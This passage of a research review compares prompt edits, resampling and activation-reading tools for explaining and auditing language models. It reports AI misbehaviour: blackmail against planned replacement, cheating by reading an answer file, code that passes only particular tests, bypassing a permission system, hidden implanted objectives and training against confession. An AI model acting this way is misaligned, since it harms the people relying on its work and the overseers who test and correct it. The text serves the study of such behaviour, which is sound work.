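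Deleting one sentence may achieve little, because the model can make the same point again a few lines later. In their other, stronger test, they resampled every sentence about the source of the note until the model wrote something else. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, whereas changing the author of the note in the prompt had lowered it to 7.4%. Explicit statements about the previous instance thus seem to account for only part of the effect. The author's identity may also influence R1 without appearing in such sentences, or the prompt edit may have changed something besides that identity.

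Resampling can also reveal causes that no prompt edit would find. In a guessing game with unreliable hints, Kimi K2.5 cheated by reading the answer from a file in 6 of 99 runs. Singh and colleagues kept only the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those 6 runs and let the model continue from there. It cheated in 25 of 29 continuations, although the paragraph only went over the rules and the restrictions on how to play. The prompt was the same in every run, so the difference came from the opening paragraph. They tested one paragraph, from a run chosen because it cheated, so the result shows that a chance opening can have a large effect but not how often this happens.

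*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) develops these methods and argues that a single piece of reasoning is a poor basis for explaining a model, because the same prompt could have led to many others. In scenarios where models blackmail someone who plans to replace them, the reasoning sometimes mentions self-preservation. Resampling those sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail, so the stated wish to survive probably did not drive the blackmail.

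They also compared resampling with inserting sentences written by hand, which is quicker and more common. The inserted sentences had small and unstable effects on the models' decisions, probably because a model would rarely have written them itself, so they were off-distribution inputs. Resampling avoids this by generating many continuations and keeping one with the desired content, so every sentence is one the model could have produced.

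Their last finding concerns hints that influence an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. Such a hint's influence built up gradually over the reasoning instead of coming from any single sentence, and it persisted when they removed the hint from the prompt but kept the reasoning already written. An investigator who deletes a sentence from a prompt therefore has to let the model reason again from the beginning, or the old reasoning will preserve part of that sentence's effect.

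## Whether reading internal activity predicts the effect of an edit

The investigations of Gemini, Kimi and Mythos 5 each covered one action that researchers had chosen by hand. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure in *Would This Change Your Answer?* and collected thousands of prompt edits with measured effects, which they used to test three tools that read a model's activations. If such a tool reveals why a model did something, its users should be better at predicting which edits will change the model's behaviour.

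This is probably the most direct comparison so far between reading a network and querying it, and the tools gave no advantage. The result is more credible because the researchers helped develop two of the three tools.

### An automated investigation

Their program, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. Sample: the target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.
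2. Screen: another model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt. For each behaviour it writes a yes/no question that decides whether an answer shows it.
3. Investigate: Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and a third model applies the same yes/no question to every answer.
4. Verify: in a separate run, Opus scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the program discards explanations with low scores.

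An investigation of this kind costs about $1.90 in fees for Opus.

In one case, the user asked the target, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, to explain a short animation program. The program's function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, or made the equivalent mistake, in 26 of 30 answers. After Opus renamed the two parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

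| Edit | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed (a, b) | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Both renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

Gemma apparently relied on the names' associations instead of the arithmetic. The two names had to occur together, so removing either one prevented most of the errors. Kimi's reasons for disclosure could substitute for each other, which made them much harder to find with single edits.

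Opus's written explanation also shows why one shouldn't rely on such explanations alone. Opus rejects the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code, because the error persisted when the user asked it to point out bugs. But that request halved the error rate, so something besides the names seems to matter. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, and they base every score on the edits' measured effects.

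### Counterfactual simulatability

Their standard for a good explanation, counterfactual simulatability, comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). It is how well an explanation of one answer helps someone predict the model's answers to other inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader.

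Let C be the set of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer. For a question x′ in C, let h(x′) be the answer a person infers and o(x′) the answer the model gives. Chen and colleagues measure two things:

precision = share of questions in C for which h(x′) = o(x′)

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions in C

An explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question could have high precision, but its generality would be low.

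GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Based on this explanation, a reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered the opposite. On yes/no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

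A precision score doesn't show how well a reader would have predicted the answers without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore uses a two-phase experiment to test whether explanations improve the predictions of people and of language models. Karvonen and colleagues also compare predictions made with and without a tool, but all their predictors are AI agents, so the test doesn't show whether a person would understand a tool's output.

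Each investigation yielded up to four claims of the form "this edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Edits with effects in between were dropped. With 30 answers to each prompt, the standard error of a difference is at most 13 points, so the wide gap between the two cutoffs keeps chance from mislabelling many claims.

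The false claims are not easy to spot, because each one is about an edit that Opus had selected as promising enough to try. The researchers also removed claims that had vague causes, involved edits that changed several things at once, or described effects they could not reproduce. That left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma.

### The scores

The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. It read the transcript and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. In three of the four conditions it could also query one tool up to five times:

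- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activations at a chosen token in ordinary words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the most active internal features at a chosen token, with a short label for each.

The table shows the AUC for Opus and two other predictors on the Gemma claims. AUC here is how often a predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one.

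| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool raised any predictor's score, and two tools lowered Gemini's score considerably. With Opus as the predictor, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of queries and the number of tokens per query. The change in AUC was always between −0.012 and +0.004, and it was not reliably different from zero in any setting. They also had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help. The results were the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full set of claims without the quality filters.

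A score of 0.81 seems to leave room for improvement, but nobody knows how much, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the tools gave no advantage even on the 933 claims where the transcript alone left the predictor unsure.

### The cause, the behaviour and the missing link

The tools did influence the predictions. With access to a tool, Opus reversed its yes/no judgement on 8% to 16% of claims, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims.

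Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the outputs of the natural-language autoencoder. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected the two. A judge model found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Including the tokens that Opus hadn't chosen to look at raised this to 1.2%.

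Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Used alone, they gave an AUC of 0.60. Adding them to the prediction from the transcript improved it by only 0.001.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer's channel. The name also appeared in the prompt as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped Gemma from looking up "xqc". The descriptions of Gemma's activations were full of references to famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter. Opus had judged this correctly from the transcript alone, where it had identified the default as the only place in the prompt that contained "xqc".

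Reading a network's activations may not be enough to predict the effect of an edit. Suppose two networks each store a in one neuron and b in another, but the first outputs a and the second outputs b. When a = 1 and b = 1, both networks have the same activations and the same output. Changing a to 0 changes only the first network's output, because the networks differ only in the weights after these neurons. We therefore can't tell which network we have from the activations for the original input.

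In a large model, activations in later layers might still carry traces of what influenced what. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the information is missing or current tools fail to extract it. They suggest training the tools on CHIVE's data to find out. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that current oracles often give vague or invented answers. Their improved training made oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable.

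### Models that predict their own behaviour

A model might have information about itself that no reader of its transcripts has. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no to tens of thousands of CHIVE claims about their own behaviour. On new claims, the trained models came within 0.03 AUC of Opus, which is much stronger than one of the two target models.

The skill carried over to a different task. Users asked for a moral judgement and added their own opinion, and the model had to predict whether removing the opinion would change its answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus. The trained Qwen3-8B did less well on quiz questions with a planted hint, where it still answered yes in 53% of the cases where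 the hint had made no difference.

These gains don't require self-knowledge, since the training data would also teach an outsider how the model behaves. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then trained both on claims about Llama. A model with privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that others lack, should predict itself better than the other model predicts it, but neither Qwen nor Llama did.

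The question isn't settled, because Li and others found privileged access with the same two models on the narrower task of planted hints. One possible reason for the difference is that CHIVE's behaviours are so varied that both models were still learning the target's general habits, which would hide any smaller advantage.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

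### What an edit can settle

The comparison favours querying in one respect, because the researchers used edits to find the right answers. They chose behaviours that an edit could explain cleanly, and most were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations, but they still regard failure on simple cases as a bad sign for harder ones.

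The rules also exclude interventions inside the model. This is fair, because a predictor that could change activations would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict, but it leaves out much of what internal access allows. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, used such interventions to study a prompt edit. They gave two models accounts of moral conflicts, each with or without a user's suggestion that its author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the researchers found that only 113 of 500 responses acknowledged it.

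To find where the suggestion acted, Im and colleagues kept the model's response fixed and compared its next-token probabilities under the two prompts. They trained a small module that adds a correction z to the activations h at each token,

h′ = h + z

so that the model with one prompt gives the probabilities it would have given with the other. Integrated gradients then showed which corrections mattered most, and swapping activations in the original model tested the result. A substantial part of the suggestion's influence passed through the tokens of the question and through line breaks and punctuation. Rerunning edited prompts would not have revealed this. But Im and colleagues started from an edit that they had already run, so their method locates an effect and doesn't predict one.

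CHIVE also did not test any tool that reads weights or traces circuits. The attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues show causal links explicitly, so they might predict the effect of an edit better on prompts where the method works.

### Finding behaviours that someone has implanted

The three tools had looked useful in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden trait and investigators who don't know the trait try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had learned which behaviors are rated highly by reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and it did those things. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

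Three of four teams discovered this objective. All three had the model and its training data, while the unsuccessful team could only send prompts. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to find the revealing training documents, but Marks and colleagues showed that a simpler text search would also have found them. The game therefore shows the value of full access more clearly than that of reading activations.

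Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea in *AuditBench* with 56 models, 14 hidden behaviours and an AI investigator. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tools had a helper model write many varied prompts. One of these tools gave the target model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the rate to 58.0%.

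Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had then received basic training not to confess. One of these models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, though two of the prompting tools reached 15. On models with stronger training against confession, these tools lowered the average success rate by more than three percentage points.

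Part of the problem was that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. One model secretly wrote code that passed only particular tests. The sparse autoencoder listed features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A better investigator might therefore get more from the same tools, and perhaps from CHIVE as well.

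The way researchers implant a behaviour can also make it unusually easy to read from a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a single narrow subject. The change in activations revealed the subject even on unrelated text. An agent given these differences was more than twice as good as one that could only send prompts at naming the general aim of the training. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

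Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models in seven ways to have the same quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied greatly with the training method. The tools were often less successful when the researchers built the quirk into the model's normal training, which is closer to how unwanted behaviour would arise in practice.

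These results help reconcile the auditing games with CHIVE. An investigator looking for an implanted secret can search the activations for a subject that appears nowhere in the prompt. In the randomNum case, the cause was in the prompt, and the difficulty was telling it apart from everything else there.

### Cases with no clean edit

Tools that read a model's internal activity are most needed when editing the prompt can't answer the question. Suppose a model behaves well and its developer suspects that it recognised a test without saying so. The transcript wouldn't show this, and removing the signs of a test from the prompt would also change the situation the prompt describes.

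Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. A developer can use it to weaken the model's representation of being in a test, without changing the prompt, and see whether the behaviour changes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. But steering can have side effects. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

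Developers also use readings without any intervention. In its published safety assessments, Anthropic has stated, for example, that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. CHIVE's results suggest that activation readings are weak evidence for such counterfactual claims. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal conclusions from these tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention. Readings taken after the action have a further weakness, because a representation of having deceived someone is different from an intention to deceive.

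Karvonen and colleagues tested another defence of the tools, which is that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. They checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a model's behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. Two older Claude models, given only a description of each behaviour, named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guesses easier. Researchers could also use a tool to choose among guesses, especially for a cause in the training data, which no edit to the prompt can confirm.

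Nanda made a more general argument in 2025 about detecting deception in very advanced AI. Because a deceptive model could output whatever its overseers want to hear, many researchers, once including Nanda, thought that only its internals could provide reliable evidence. He now argues that interpretability isn't reliable enough either, because its tools make errors and failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. He expects neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour to become highly reliable without a breakthrough, and recommends using both because they may fail in different cases.

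Using both behavioural tests and internal readings helps more when they miss different models. Suppose the tests miss 20% of deceptive models and the readings miss 30%. If the failures are independent, both methods miss only 6%. If the readings catch only models that the tests also catch, 20% still go undetected. CHIVE's behaviours were close to the second case, since nearly everything useful in the readings was already in the transcript. The overlap may be smaller when a model has a suspicion that it never writes down, but researchers have no measured answers for checking the readings in such cases.
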